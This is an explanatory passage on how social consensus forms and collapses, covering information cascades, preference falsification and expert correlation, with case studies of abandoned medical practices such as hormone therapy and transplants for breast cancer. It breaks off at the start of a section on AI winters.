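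Suppose that 80% of people privately oppose the government but nobody says so until an incident provokes 5% into speaking out. Another 10% have c = 0.9 and join once open opposition reaches 5%. A further 25% have c = 0.7 and join at 15%, and 40% have c = 0.4 and join at 30%. Open opposition grows from 5% to 15%, then 40%, then 80%. The remaining 20% sincerely support the government, but they also have c = 0.4, so they give in at 70%. Public opposition has gone from zero to 100%, while private opposition has stayed at 80%. If the incident had provoked only 4%, nobody else would have joined.

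Kuran uses this mechanism to explain why revolutions surprise even well-informed people. In September 1977, sixteen months before Iran's monarchy fell, the CIA concluded in a study that the Shah's position was very secure. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates that the Shah would survive. Once people stopped hiding their grievances, the revolution seemed inevitable.

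Followers in a cascade, by contrast, sincerely favor the choice they make in public. Kuran defines a private preference as the position a person would take in a secret ballot. Carol adopted against her own signal because Ann and Bob had adopted, but she would also vote to adopt in a secret ballot, since she thinks adopting is probably right.

The table sets out what each cause would typically look like.

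| Cause | People who learn of the event but see nobody react | Secret ballot before the event | What comes to light | The new consensus after a later contrary finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thin cascade breaks | Split according to their own evidence | Favours the old view | A few people's evidence | Can break easily |
| An avalanche | Split according to their own evidence | Favours the old view | A large stock of older evidence | Usually holds |
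| Common evidence | Nearly all change their minds | Favours the old view | The new finding | Holds if the finding was strong |
| Preference falsification ends | Mostly stay silent | Already opposes the old view | Opinions people already held | Depends on whether it is still safe to speak |
| Payoffs or sanctions change | Change what they do | Favours the old view | Little about who is right | Lasts while the new payoffs do |

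### Why a sudden shift is weak evidence of a cascade

People who infer a cascade from the speed of a shift are relying on an argument like this:

1. A consensus reversed quickly and almost completely after a public event.
2. The event supplied too little evidence to justify the reversal.
3. Only a collapsing cascade makes a large group reverse on so little evidence.
4. Therefore a cascade collapsed.

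A sudden reversal may reflect only a small change in confidence, because a count of people on each side doesn't show how sure they were. Suppose a hundred experts, each working alone, have lost confidence in a treatment over many years and are now 55% sure it works. A report that is right 60% of the time then finds that it doesn't. Their confidence falls to 45%, so all hundred change sides without copying anyone.

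The same example shows why it is hard to show that an event supplied too little evidence to justify a reversal. A weak report justified switching sides, but it would not have justified going from near certainty in one view to near certainty in the other. To judge whether a reversal was excessive, an observer needs to know how confident people were before and after it.

A consensus that reverses on little evidence need not be a cascade, since the end of preference falsification can have the same effect. Bikhchandani and colleagues argued that cascades would nonetheless explain why fragile consensuses are common. In the rival theories they considered, a small shock has a large effect only if people happen to be near the borderline between two actions, whereas cascades tend to leave people there. This is a reason to suspect cascades in a field whose consensus keeps reversing. It helps much less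 with a single case picked because the consensus collapsed, since picking cases that way favours groups that were near the borderline for whatever reason.

Even if a cascade did collapse, the new view may still have some basis. In the running example, it is slightly more likely to be right than the view it replaced.

### When both explanations are true

The event that breaks a cascade is itself evidence, and people then start using their own evidence too. In the earlier example of a hundred people in an adopt cascade, the group can reverse after one contrary disclosure and two unfavourable private signals, all equally strong. The people who copied make up nearly all of the visible shift but supplied none of the new evidence.

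Many followers would have switched even if they had seen nobody else do so, because the disclosure alone would have changed the minds of those with unfavourable signals. About 70% of followers hold such signals if adopting is wrong, and about 30% if it is right. It is therefore more useful to ask how much smaller the shift would have been if people had not seen one another's choices than to ask whether copying or evidence caused it.

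### Comparing people who could and couldn't see others

The most direct test is whether people who learned of the event, but not of anyone's reaction to it, changed their choices as much as everyone else. Salganik, Dodds and Watts made this comparison in the music experiment used earlier to illustrate path dependence (*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, 2006). They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 unknown songs. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were split among eight separate "worlds" and also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song.

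Download counts made popular songs more popular and unpopular ones less so in all eight worlds. They also made it harder to predict which songs would succeed. Both effects were larger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity. The best songs, judged by the choices of people who saw no counts, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Since the songs were the same and people were assigned to worlds at random, the extra variation must have come from social influence. Salganik and colleagues call the pattern only "reminiscent of (but not identical to)" information cascades.

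Outside an experiment, we see only one history. Someone who saw only one of the experiment's parallel worlds would have found a clear favourite and could easily have credited its success to its quality. Professions or countries with little contact between them can sometimes roughly substitute for parallel worlds. If they all reach the same new view after the same report, common evidence becomes a more likely explanation. If they settle on different views, copying within each group is a better explanation, provided that they had similar evidence and incentives to begin with.

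In *The Sound of Silence*, Zhang (2009) looked for copying in the American system for allocating kidneys from deceased donors. A points system ranks the compatible patients, and each kidney goes down the list until somebody accepts it. A patient who receives an offer therefore knows that everyone ahead of her refused, but not why. Zhang studied 9,384 decisions by 338 patients in part of Texas, who accepted 2.9% of the offers.

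In 58 cases, both kidneys came from the same donor. On average, the 30th patient accepted one and the 45th accepted the other. Zhang treats this gap as initial evidence that refusals lead to more refusals. The evidence is weak, because the comparison always puts the kidney that was accepted sooner in the first group, which would produce a gap even by chance alone.

The statistical analysis is more persuasive. After allowing for recorded differences between patients and between kidneys, Zhang found that each earlier refusal made acceptance less likely. The estimate implies that 30 refusals reduce the odds of acceptance by about a third.

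Alternatively, everyone may have known of some defect that the records don't mention. Such a defect would put off the first patient as much as the fortieth, whereas people who learn from refusals should think worse of a kidney the more patients have refused it. Zhang fitted a model of each explanation to the data, and the model in which patients learn from refusals fit significantly better. That comparison depends on assumptions about how the unrecorded quality of kidneys varies.

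The study is therefore good evidence that people learn from others' choices, but it doesn't show a cascade collapsing. Patients in the model still give some weight to their own doctors' opinions, so they are not strictly in a cascade. The process also ends with the first acceptance, so nobody can observe how that acceptance would affect later patients.

A shared cause is easy to mistake for copying. Zhang cites Coleman, Katz and Menzel's 1966 study of how doctors adopted the antibiotic tetracycline. The study became a classic example of influence between colleagues, but Van den Bulte and Lilien re-analysed it in 2001 and found that marketing explained the pattern instead.

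Researchers can avoid some of these problems by controlling what people see. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite field experiments on hiring in which employers treated a long spell of unemployment as a sign that other employers had rejected the applicant. Researchers can vary the length of the spell while keeping the applicant's other qualifications the same, so an unrecorded weakness can't explain the result.

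### What people believed before and after

Anonymous surveys are the best check for preference falsification. If people already opposed the consensus in anonymous answers before the event, they were hiding their views. If anonymous and public answers moved together, falsification explains little of the shift. In the example based on Kuran's model, an anonymous survey would have found 80% opposed both before and after the uprising. The later survey would also have shown that a fifth of the new opposition was insincere. These surveys only work if people trust the promise of anonymity, and they may not where dissent is dangerous.

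An anonymous survey that asks only which side people are on can't distinguish a cascade from common evidence. In a wrong adopt cascade at p = 0.7, every follower would honestly say that adopting is right. If the survey also asked how sure they were, their average answer should be 66%. If it asked what their own evidence suggested, 70% would say it was against adopting. The question about their own evidence is probably more useful, because people in the laboratory experiments became much too confident in a long run of identical choices. But people who have held a view for years may struggle to separate what they found out themselves from what they absorbed from colleagues.

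Another check is whether the event justified so large a change of belief. Researchers could give the old and new evidence to a panel who know the subject but haven't heard how the field reacted, and compare the panel's change in confidence with the field's. If the two changes are similar, the evidence is enough to explain the shift, although people may also have copied one another.

If the field moved much further than the panel, the event alone doesn't explain the shift. Either the reversal of a thin cascade or an avalanche would produce this gap, but in an avalanche the older evidence would fully justify the field's larger change.

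### Reasons, order and later shocks

Finding out what people knew before they changed their minds helps separate a thin break from an avalanche. An avalanche should bring out many separate pieces of older evidence, such as unpublished results or cases that people had noticed themselves. If most converts can name only the same two or three colleagues who changed their minds first, they probably copied those colleagues, which suggests a thin break. Citing the same trial is not in itself a sign of copying, because everyone who had read a decisive trial would cite it anyway.

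The reasons people give afterwards are not very reliable. Kuran notes that once a revolution has exposed hidden conflicts, a writer can explain it with almost any social theory. Individual converts may similarly remember doubts they never had. Private letters, dated notes and rejected manuscripts from before the event are better evidence.

The order in which people change position can also help distinguish the two. People who are copying should switch after those they watch, while people responding to a finding should switch when they learn of it, however their colleagues have reacted. In Kuran's model, the people who most dislike pretending speak out first, and those most attached to the old order hold out longest. Someone with a secure job or no career left to protect would also have less to lose by speaking out early.

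The order in which people change their minds can be misleading on its own, because well-connected people often get news first. If they read a report on Monday and their colleagues read it on Friday, the colleagues will seem to be copying them even if everyone judged the report independently. Sales representatives who visit prominent doctors first would create the same impression.

Early moves also differ in how much they reveal. In Zhang's model, a refusal by a patient whose tissue matches the donor's perfectly is strong evidence that the kidney is poor, since she had an unusually good reason to accept. The next few patients are near the top of the list and can wait for a better offer, so their refusals reveal little. Refusals by patients further down reveal more, because those patients are less likely to get a better offer. Near the end of the list, refusals reveal less again, because more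 of them are reactions to earlier refusals. Similarly, asking which early converts had reason to keep the old view is more useful than counting them.

Later contrary findings offer a further test of the new view. A credible one should unsettle a thin consensus but barely affect one that rests on a large release of evidence. Survival alone proves little, because a thin cascade that breaks returns to its old consensus two thirds of the time. Its social belief is then back at 0.753, so the chance of its breaking and recovering after each of three contrary disclosures is (2/3)³, or about 30%. An observer should therefore check whether people started disagreeing after each finding, as well as where they ended up.

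False beliefs can also sustain themselves. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts reversed the popularity rankings in an online music market with 12,207 participants. Most songs' false popularity became real, but the market as a whole did not settle into the reversed ranking. A new consensus may therefore last simply because people keep seeing its popularity.

No single check separates all five causes. A researcher studying an abandoned operation or a change of opinion about AI will usually have one history, incomplete surveys and no record of people's private evidence, so she may be able to rule out only some of the causes.

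### How many independent experts a consensus contains

When a hundred experts support a new view, their number matters less than how closely their mistakes are related. Suppose that each of n experts estimates the same quantity with equal accuracy, and that the correlation between any two experts' errors is r. Averaging n independent estimates divides the variance of the error by n. Averaging correlated ones multiplies the variance by (1 + (n − 1)r)/n instead. The average is therefore as accurate as that of

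n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent experts. With a hundred experts and a correlation of 0.3, this is

100 / (1 + 99 × 0.3) = 100 / 30.7 = 3.3.

The table shows how this effective number changes with the size of the group and the correlation.

| Number of experts | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 50.3 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 91.0 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

The effective number of experts cannot exceed 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.3, any number of experts is worth at most 3.33 independent ones. If properly weighted, the estimate of an equally accurate outsider whose errors are unrelated to theirs adds the equivalent of one full independent expert, far more than another thousand experts of the original kind would add.

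The formula also works with the average correlation when errors are more correlated between some experts than others. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that 98 people form their views from seven independent studies, with 14 people relying entirely on each. Each person's errors match those of 13 others and are uncorrelated with those of the remaining 84, so the average correlation is 13/97. The formula then gives 98/(1 + 13) = 7, the number of studies.

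Frequent agreement between experts doesn't show that their errors are highly correlated. Two excellent forecasters will usually agree because both are usually right. A better way to estimate the correlation is to check whether the experts tended to make the same mistakes on past questions whose answers are now known. Even that estimate may be too low just after a major public event, when everyone is relying on the same report.

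The formula is only a rough guide for yes-or-no judgements, and in a strict cascade it is better to work out what each choice revealed. At p = 0.7, the consensus carries about as much information as 1.3 private signals, whether it has ten followers or a million.

### Whether it is reasonable to follow

Following others can be sensible. Carol improves her chances of choosing the right action by following Ann and Bob, even though a group of people who all reason as well as she does can settle on the wrong one.

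Zhang's simulations of the kidney patients illustrate this. A decision was right if the patient would have made it knowing the kidney's true quality. Patients made the right decision 88.2% of the time if they ignored earlier refusals, 89.1% if they learned from them, and 97.3% if they also knew earlier patients' private information. Their overall welfare scored 64.9, 88.6 and 102.2 in these three cases, compared with 102.6 under full knowledge.

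Patients were much better off learning from earlier patients' refusals than ignoring them. But learning from refusals led patients to turn down kidneys they should have accepted in 10.1% of decisions, compared with 3.9% if they ignored the refusals. Someone who hears that forty patients have refused a kidney should lower their opinion of it, but by much less than if forty doctors had examined it separately and advised against it.

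An outsider to a cascade is in a similar position. She can reasonably side with the consensus, but it doesn't justify near certainty, however large it is.

### The dispute over dependent opinions

Many philosophers hold that an opinion adds nothing if it depends entirely on one already counted. *Belief Dependence* (Barnett, 2019) quotes Adam Elga, who considers a principle of this kind "completely uncontroversial", and Thomas Kelly, who writes that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence."

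Alvin Goldman had given a probabilistic argument for this view in 2001. Suppose one expert already supports a claim. A second expert's agreement is further evidence only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. A disciple who believes whatever his guru says would agree in either case, so his agreement adds no evidence. In the running example, an independent favourable signal would multiply the odds in favour by 2.33. Bob's adoption after Ann's multiplies them by only 0.85/0.65, or 1.31, and Dan's leaves them unchanged.

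Jennifer Lackey challenged the principle in 2013. Barnett explains her argument with the example of a logic exam. Anna, Beth and Chad are about equally good at logic. Anna gives one answer, Beth gives the opposite answer, and Chad copies Beth. It seems obvious that a classmate who knows this shouldn't count the vote as two to one.

Lackey replies that it depends on how Chad copied. If he checked Beth's reasoning, or at least considered whether she was reliable, his agreement gives the classmate some further reason to trust her answer. If he copied blindly, his opinion adds nothing, but Lackey thinks this is because he was irrational. He is then no longer Beth's epistemic peer (someone with equally good evidence and reasoning), so the case can't support a principle about peers.

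Barnett responds that people can be peers in accuracy without being peers in rationality. If Chad always copies Beth, he is as accurate as she is, but his answer adds no evidence to hers. Barnett also offers a case in which everyone is rational. Dawn judges the sex of chickens by their head movements, and millions of other people judge it by their strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies either. If Dawn says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, an onlooker should consider the two equally likely, because the millions have only applied one method many times.

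On Barnett's account, a group's shared opinion is worth only as much as one member's if an onlooker could have been certain in advance that the group would agree. This applies to blind copying, the chicken case and followers in a strict cascade. The account can also give Chad's agreement extra weight in the version where he checks Beth's work, since he might have found a mistake and disagreed.

Agreement that is predictable but not certain can still be strong evidence. Two independent experts who are each right 99% of the time will agree about 98% of the time, but the second expert's agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 99. Goldman's comparison handles this case correctly because it measures how much more likely the agreement is if the claim is true than if it is false.

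The philosophical debate has mostly lacked such numbers. *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* criticizes both sides for this and uses jury theorems, which describe how often a majority vote is right, to estimate how much dependence harms a group's judgement.

How strongly a large consensus supports a view depends heavily on whether followers check it independently. Suppose that each of a hundred followers would endorse a leading expert's view 99% of the time if it were right and 94% of the time if it were wrong, because she might notice a serious flaw in a wrong view. One endorsement multiplies the odds that the view is right by only about 1.05. All hundred together multiply the odds by about 180 if the followers check independently, but still by only about 1.05 if they all make the same check and would miss the same flaws.

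## Medical practices abandoned after a single large trial

Researchers looked for cascades in medicine early on because doctors choose treatments one after another, can often see what their colleagues do, and usually have limited evidence of their own. In 1992, Bikhchandani and colleagues drew on accounts by Taylor (1979) and Robin (1984) of operations that had become popular on weak evidence and later fallen out of favour. They also quoted Burnum (1987), who wrote of "bandwagon diseases" that doctors took up mainly because everyone else did.

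The main example is tonsillectomy. For decades surgeons more or less routinely removed the tonsils of millions of children. According to Robin, most of these operations were unnecessary and some children died. No controlled study had supported the operation when surgeons adopted it. In 1938, surgeons in some English regions performed it at half the national rate and those in others at three times that rate, and the only explanation anyone could find was a difference in "medical opinion." About thirty years later, the operation was six times as common in New England as in Sweden.

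Separate local cascades would produce differences like these, but so would local teachers who trained most of the surgeons nearby. Bikhchandani and colleagues also report that tonsillectomy declined, but they don't identify a disclosure that started the decline, so the example is little help in explaining how a cascade breaks. Modern clinical trials are more useful for that because researchers can date the disclosure and count treatments before and after it.

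### Hormone therapy and the trial of 2002

Women take oestrogen, often combined with a progestin, to relieve hot flushes and other symptoms of menopause. By the 1990s many doctors also believed that it prevented heart disease. More than 40 observational studies had compared women who took hormones with women who didn't, and according to *Advances in hormone replacement therapy* the users' risk of coronary heart disease was 40–50% lower. The consensus therefore rested on much more than two or three early judgements. But the studies shared a weakness, since women who chose hormones may have been healthier to begin with, and studies with the same bias provide much weaker evidence together than the same number of independent studies.

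The Women's Health Initiative removed this bias by randomly assigning women to treatment or placebo. *Risks and benefits of estrogen plus progestin in healthy postmenopausal women* (Writing Group for the Women's Health Initiative Investigators, 2002) reported on 16,608 women aged 50 to 79. The investigators had planned to follow them for 8.5 years but stopped after an average of 5.2 because the risks of the combined pill exceeded its benefits. They put the excess at 19 serious events, such as heart attacks, strokes and cancers, for every 10,000 women treated for a year. The pill made no difference to the overall death rate.

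A doctor could hardly have discovered this from her own patients. A doctor who kept a hundred women on the pill for five years should have expected about one extra event among all the illnesses that women of that age develop anyway. The trial covered roughly 43,000 years of treatment, enough for about 80 extra events, so it was far stronger evidence than any one doctor's private signal. Even doctors who had never seen a colleague's prescriptions would have had good reason to change their own, so a fall in use after the trial does not by itself show that the consensus was fragile.

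US prescriptions for postmenopausal hormone therapy fell quickly after the trial results came out in July 2002. Hersh, Stefanick and Stafford (2004), in *National use of postmenopausal hormone therapy*, found that annual prescriptions had risen from 58 million in 1995 to 90 million in 1999 and then held steady until June 2002. In the first half of 2003, prescriptions for Prempro, the leading combined pill, were 66% lower than a year earlier, and those for Premarin, which contains only oestrogen, were 33% lower.

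The difference between the two drugs suggests that people were responding to the finding itself, because the trial had tested the combined pill while a separate trial of oestrogen alone was still running. Doctors and patients also seem to have learned of the result directly. *Is comparative effectiveness research effective?* (Howard, Kenline and colleagues, 2010) cites research showing that use fell faster and further in regions where the media covered the hormone trials more.

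The consensus had also survived an earlier contrary trial. In 1998 the Heart and Estrogen/progestin Replacement Study found that hormone therapy did not protect women with heart disease from further heart trouble, yet prescriptions were at their peak the following year. Doctors could reasonably argue that the result didn't apply to healthy women, but if the consensus had been fragile, the trial should still have weakened it.

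### Whether hormone use fell too far

Abandoning a treatment more widely than the trial justified would be better evidence of copying. The Women's Health Initiative tested whether hormones prevent chronic disease, and *Risks, Benefits, and Treatment Modalities of Menopausal Hormone Therapy* reports that participants were on average 63 years old and at least 12 years past menopause. Women seeking relief from hot flushes are usually younger. When researchers later divided the results by age or time since menopause, the risk to the heart looked quite different. The table gives the relative risks reported in *Advances in hormone replacement therapy*, where a figure below 1 means fewer cases of heart disease among women taking hormones.

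| Treatment | Group | Relative risk of coronary heart disease |
|---|---|---|
| Combined pill | Less than 10 years since menopause | 0.89 |
| Combined pill | 10–19 years | 1.22 |
| Combined pill | 20 years or more | 1.71 |
| Oestrogen alone | Aged 50–59 | 0.63 |
| Oestrogen alone | Aged 60–69 | 0.94 |
| Oestrogen alone | Aged 70–79 | 1.11 |

Few women in their fifties have heart attacks, so the estimates for them are too imprecise to prove that hormones protect their hearts. *Risks, Benefits, and Treatment Modalities of Menopausal Hormone Therapy* gives a similar estimate of 0.60 for oestrogen alone in that age group, but the margin of error runs from 0.35 to 1.04, so it includes 1, which would mean no effect. After 18 years, deaths from cardiovascular disease did not differ between the hormone and placebo groups at any age.

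Other evidence is more favourable. *Menopausal hormone therapy and women's health*, a review of reviews, describes four pooled analyses of trials in which hormones reduced heart disease and deaths among women under 60 or within ten years of menopause. In *Hormone Replacement Therapy and Cardiovascular Outcomes by Race and Ethnicity*, an observational study, women who started within five years of menopause had a 38% lower death rate than non-users. But those women had chosen to take hormones, the same weakness that misled doctors before 2002. The trial's warning about heart disease therefore applies poorly to younger women, although it remains uncertain whether hormones benefit their hearts.

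Their use of hormones nevertheless collapsed. Healio (2024) reported that, in a national US survey, the share of postmenopausal women using hormones fell from 26.9% in 1999 to 4.7% in 2020, with the steepest fall among those aged 52 to 65. *Menopause Hormone Therapy Use Drops Sharply Across United States* (Thompson, 2026) described a later study of all women over 40, in which use fell from 4.4% in 2007 to 1.7% in 2023. By 2023, only about 3.5% of women in their fifties were using hormones.

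This looks like an overreaction, because many women who could have had relief from their symptoms at a small risk probably went without it. It need not have been a cascade, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had put its most serious warning on hormone products after the trials of the early 2000s. A doctor who read the label without looking at what her colleagues did would have become cautious about younger patients too.

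Copying more plausibly explains part of the later decline. Most people who reacted to the trial itself would have done so within a few years, but use was still falling two decades later. Doctors who trained after 2002 rarely saw anyone prescribe hormones, so they may have inferred that there was little reason to, and they would have had less chance to learn how.

In November 2025 the FDA asked manufacturers to remove statements about cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and probable dementia from the boxed warnings on menopausal hormone therapies. An expert panel that the FDA convened in July had recommended removing the warnings (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA to remove boxed warnings from hormone therapies for menopause*). By February 2026 the FDA had approved new labels for six products, and it said that 29 companies had submitted changes. The warning about endometrial cancer stays on systemic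 oestrogen-only products (Pharmacy Times, 2026, *FDA Approves Drug Labeling Changes to 6 Menopausal Hormone Therapy Products*). The American Society of Clinical Oncology, quoted by Consultant360, still advises against such treatment for anyone who has had breast cancer.

ABC News (2025) reported in *FDA removes 'black box' warning label on hormone replacement therapy for menopause* that the FDA now believes fear based on outdated analysis led millions of women to avoid hormones. The agency's decision is an official interpretation of evidence that was mostly public already. If low use depends on a weak consensus among doctors, the new labels might reverse it quickly. However, researchers who reported figures for 2007 to 2023 had expected use to rise in recent years as awareness grew, and it fell instead, so that consensus has not been fragile so far. A rebound after the label change would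 be hard to interpret, since a milder warning may also make doctors less afraid of being sued.

### Heart drugs that seemed to work

Doctors can also reach a wrong consensus without copying one another if their own evidence misleads them all in the same way. In the 1980s they knew that patients who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die. They prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats, and each doctor could see on the patient's heart tracing that the drugs suppressed them.

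The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), with results published in 1989 and 1991, tested whether suppressing irregular heartbeats with drugs after a heart attack saved lives. Over an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo. A doctor with twenty such patients would have expected about one extra death, in a group where some deaths were likely anyway. If doctors had pooled their private evidence before the trial, they would have become even more confident in the drugs, because heart tracings showed fewer irregular beats. Only a comparison of deaths could correct the mistake. The result was strong enough to justify abandoning the drugs for these patients, whatever other doctors did.

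### Transplants for breast cancer

High-dose chemotherapy for breast cancer had much weaker support. Doctors collected stem cells from a patient's bone marrow or blood, gave her enough chemotherapy to destroy her marrow, and returned the cells so the marrow could regrow. They hoped the larger dose would kill cancers that ordinary treatment could not.

Howard and colleagues trace the evidence from the 1980s, when doctors reported that tumours responded to the treatment but had no comparison groups. In 1993, Peters and colleagues reported that their patients did better than similar women treated in earlier years. That study had only 85 patients, and the treatment itself killed 12% of them, according to *High-dose carboplatin, thiotepa and cyclophosphamide (CTC) with peripheral blood stem cell support*. In 1995, a South African team led by Bezwoda published a randomised trial in which the transplants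 lengthened survival.

An audit found in 2000 that the South African result was fraudulent, but by then it had helped to win over doctors and patients. It may also have influenced professional evaluators. The Blue Cross and Blue Shield Association, a body of US health insurers, assessed the treatment in 1988, 1990 and 1994 and found too little evidence each time, but its 1996 assessment was favourable.

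The treatment's popularity then delayed the trials that might have overturned the consensus behind it. Women could have a transplant without joining a trial, and many didn't want to risk being assigned to ordinary chemotherapy. Howard and colleagues estimate that fewer than 10% of the women who had transplants in the 1990s were in a randomised trial. They think faster enrolment would probably have produced results before 1999.

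In April 1999, oncologists released summaries of five trials. In four of them, the transplants made no significant difference to survival, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Interim Results of Large Trials of High-Dose Chemotherapy*. The exception was another South African trial, whose data the same investigator had also invented. None of the four was overwhelming evidence on its own. One enrolled 553 women, but the National Cancer Institute reports that only 199 were randomly assigned, because the researchers included only those whose cancer had responded to initial treatment. Allen Lichter, an oncologist quoted by CancerNetwork, warned against settling such an important question on that study alone, since it had analysed only 184 patients.

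Howard and colleagues analysed 15,847 transplants from a registry that covered about 60% of those performed in the United States. The number of transplants per month peaked in March 1998 and fell steeply after researchers presented the trial results in May 1999. A year later it was below 20% of the peak.

The fraud probably did more to spread the treatment than its exposure did to end it. The decline began in 1998, and the audit took place in 2000. These dates do not fit the account in BIDMC's *Breast Cancer Treatment* (2020), a hospital's article for patients, which says that the treatment ended when the fabricated data came to light. Doctors also did not need to know about the fraud to change their minds. Suppose that each trial was an independent signal, right 70% of the time, and that doctors began at even odds. Four trials against the treatment and the two fraudulent South African trials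 in its favour would leave a 16% chance that it worked. Without the fraudulent trials, the chance would be 3%.

The size of the swing isn't good evidence of copying either. The transplants were expensive and often had debilitating side effects, so a woman had good reason to refuse one as soon as she thought it was no better than ordinary chemotherapy. Even if everyone reached that conclusion separately, use would still fall almost to zero.

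When a thin cascade breaks, people start using their own evidence again, so hospitals with better results should have kept offering transplants for longer. Howard and colleagues compared 122 hospitals and found no such difference. Hospitals with above-average survival stopped a median of 15 months after January 1999, the same as the whole group. This suggests that the trials outweighed local experience, but the evidence is modest because a hospital's survival rate depends partly on which patients it admits.

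The hospitals that had taken part in the trials were the best informed, but they weren't the first to stop, taking a median of 21 months. Some were still enrolling patients in other studies, and some of their doctors had built careers on the treatment. Most hospitals seem never to have deliberately decided to stop. Their average volume fell from 1.6 transplants a month to 0.6 over the two years before they stopped, which led Howard and colleagues to conclude that patients and referring doctors had turned away first. Insurance probably mattered little, since hospitals in states that required insurers to cover the treatment stopped about as quickly as the others.

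A few researchers thought that the field had moved too far. *NCI Urges Support of Ongoing Breast Cancer Transplant Trial*, in Oncology NEWS International, reported that the director of the National Cancer Institute appealed to oncologists in 2000 to support a struggling transplant trial. A larger Dutch trial in 2003 suggested why some patients might still have wanted a transplant. Zepf's *Tips from Other Journals* reported that the share of patients free of relapse after five years was ten percentage points higher with a transplant, although no other trial had shown this. Patients had to weigh this benefit against a 0.9–4.6% risk of dying from the treatment and a higher rate of later tumours. By 2010, Howard and colleagues saw little prospect of further trials. Trials had struggled to recruit women who would accept ordinary treatment while the consensus favoured transplants, and few women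 would accept a transplant once that consensus had reversed.

The initial evidence was weak, as a cascade would require, but the reversal was triggered by a large trial. Doctors' response to this better evidence explains most of the collapse, even if none of them copied each other.

### Practices that outlasted contrary evidence

Howard and colleagues regard the transplants as something of an outlier because doctors usually abandon a treatment slowly and incompletely. The table compares five US cases. The hormone figure uses Hersh and colleagues' projection for 2003, and the other figures come from Howard and colleagues.

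| Treatment | Contrary evidence | Use afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Transplants for breast cancer | Trials reported in 1999 | Under 20% of the peak after one year |
| Calcium channel blockers after a heart attack | Studies in the mid-1990s | About 25% of the peak after three years |
| Breathing therapy for chronic lung disease | Trial published in 1983 | About 50% of the 1983 level after three years |
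| Hormone therapy | Trial published in 2002 | About 63% of the 1999 level in 2003 |
| Doxazosin for high blood pressure | ALLHAT trial | 78% of the peak after three years |

The breathing therapy used a machine to push air into patients' lungs. Of 37 hospitals that offered it in 1983, 23 still did three years later, and neither teaching hospitals nor those with more board-certified doctors stopped sooner. The doxazosin case is harder to interpret. Patients taking the drug for high blood pressure had substantially more cardiovascular problems in the trial, but doctors also prescribe it for an enlarged prostate, so some patients had no reason to stop.

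If these practices had been cascades based on little information, and doctors had understood this, a good public trial should have ended them quickly. Doctors may instead have treated their colleagues' habits as independent evidence, as participants did in the laboratory experiments. But Howard and colleagues offer more ordinary explanations: US doctors earn more by providing more services, manufacturers promote their products, and fear of malpractice claims and faith in new technology encourage treatment. Specialists also tend to respond to a bad result by trying to improve the technique. When chest X-rays failed as a screening test for lung cancer, for example, researchers began testing other kinds of screening.

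Knee surgery shows how patients' demand and doctors' experience can sustain a practice. Surgeons often trim a torn meniscus, a pad of cartilage in the knee, through small incisions. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that more than 465,000 Americans have this operation each year. In 2013, the METEOR trial compared the operation with physical therapy in patients who also had osteoarthritis. After six months, the two groups' scores for physical function differed by 2.4 points, which could easily have been due to chance.

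People in pain want something done, and those who have surgery when their pain is at its worst will often improve afterwards, even if the operation did nothing. The surgeon and the patient then each have what seems to be private evidence that the operation works, and the patient may recommend it to friends. The surgeon is also paid for operating. The trial evidence also left some room for disagreement, and a 2016 review that Herrera-Perez and colleagues quote called for more research into which patients benefit.

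Publishing a trial often isn't enough to end a practice, so researchers now run trials of ways to make doctors stop. *Randomized controlled trials in de-implementation research* counts 227 randomised trials of methods for reducing low-value care, 85% of which tried to change what doctors do. The best-known abandoned practices are therefore a misleading sample, because people remember the ones that collapsed, while a treatment whose use falls by a fifth in three years attracts little attention.

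### How often trials contradict established practice

Researchers call it a "medical reversal" when a trial finds that an established practice is no better than doing less or than an older treatment, whether or not doctors then change what they do. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad et al., 2013) reviewed ten years of articles in one leading journal. Of the 363 articles that tested an established practice, 146 (40%) contradicted it, 138 (38%) supported it, and the rest were inconclusive.

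Herrera-Perez and colleagues examined 3,017 randomised trials from three leading journals and found 396 reversals, or 13%. Part of the difference between 13% and 40% comes from what each group counted. The larger review included 1,373 trials of new treatments, which can't contradict established practice. Excluding them raises the share to 24%, still well below 40%.

Even that figure depends on judgement, because Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted a practice as established if guidelines recommended it or if they could show that doctors used it outside trials. Some of the practices may therefore never have been common. Systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question, confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals and were inconclusive about 109. The researchers found no review for the other 78. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* (Haslam, Gill and colleagues,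 2021) identified 64 more reversals in three cancer journals between 2009 and 2018.

These percentages do not measure how much of medicine is wrong, because researchers are more likely to test practices that somebody already doubts. They also do not show how many of the mistaken practices began as cascades. Doctors were wrong about hormones because of biased studies, and about the heart drugs because of a misleading measurement.

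Support for medical practices can be thin. *Reproducibility of Published Randomized Controlled Trial Results in Cardiovascular Surgery* summarises a review by Niven and colleagues of 158 intensive care practices tested in randomised trials. They found attempts to repeat the result for only 66 of the practices, and in 56% of those cases the later findings were inconsistent with the original.

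## AI winters as collapses of expectation

An AI winter is a sharp fall in both funding for artificial intelligence and public expectations of it. Popular histories blame three such falls on single publications: a 1966 report on machine translation, a 1969 book on neural networks and a 1973 report to a British research council. Each fall looks like a cascade that one disclosure broke. But unlike a medical trial, which produces new measurements, these publications mostly judged work that others had already done. Such a judgement could end a field's support if that support was weak, if insiders already had doubts, if the research had plainly failed, or if the author was advising the field's only funders.

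### Machine translation

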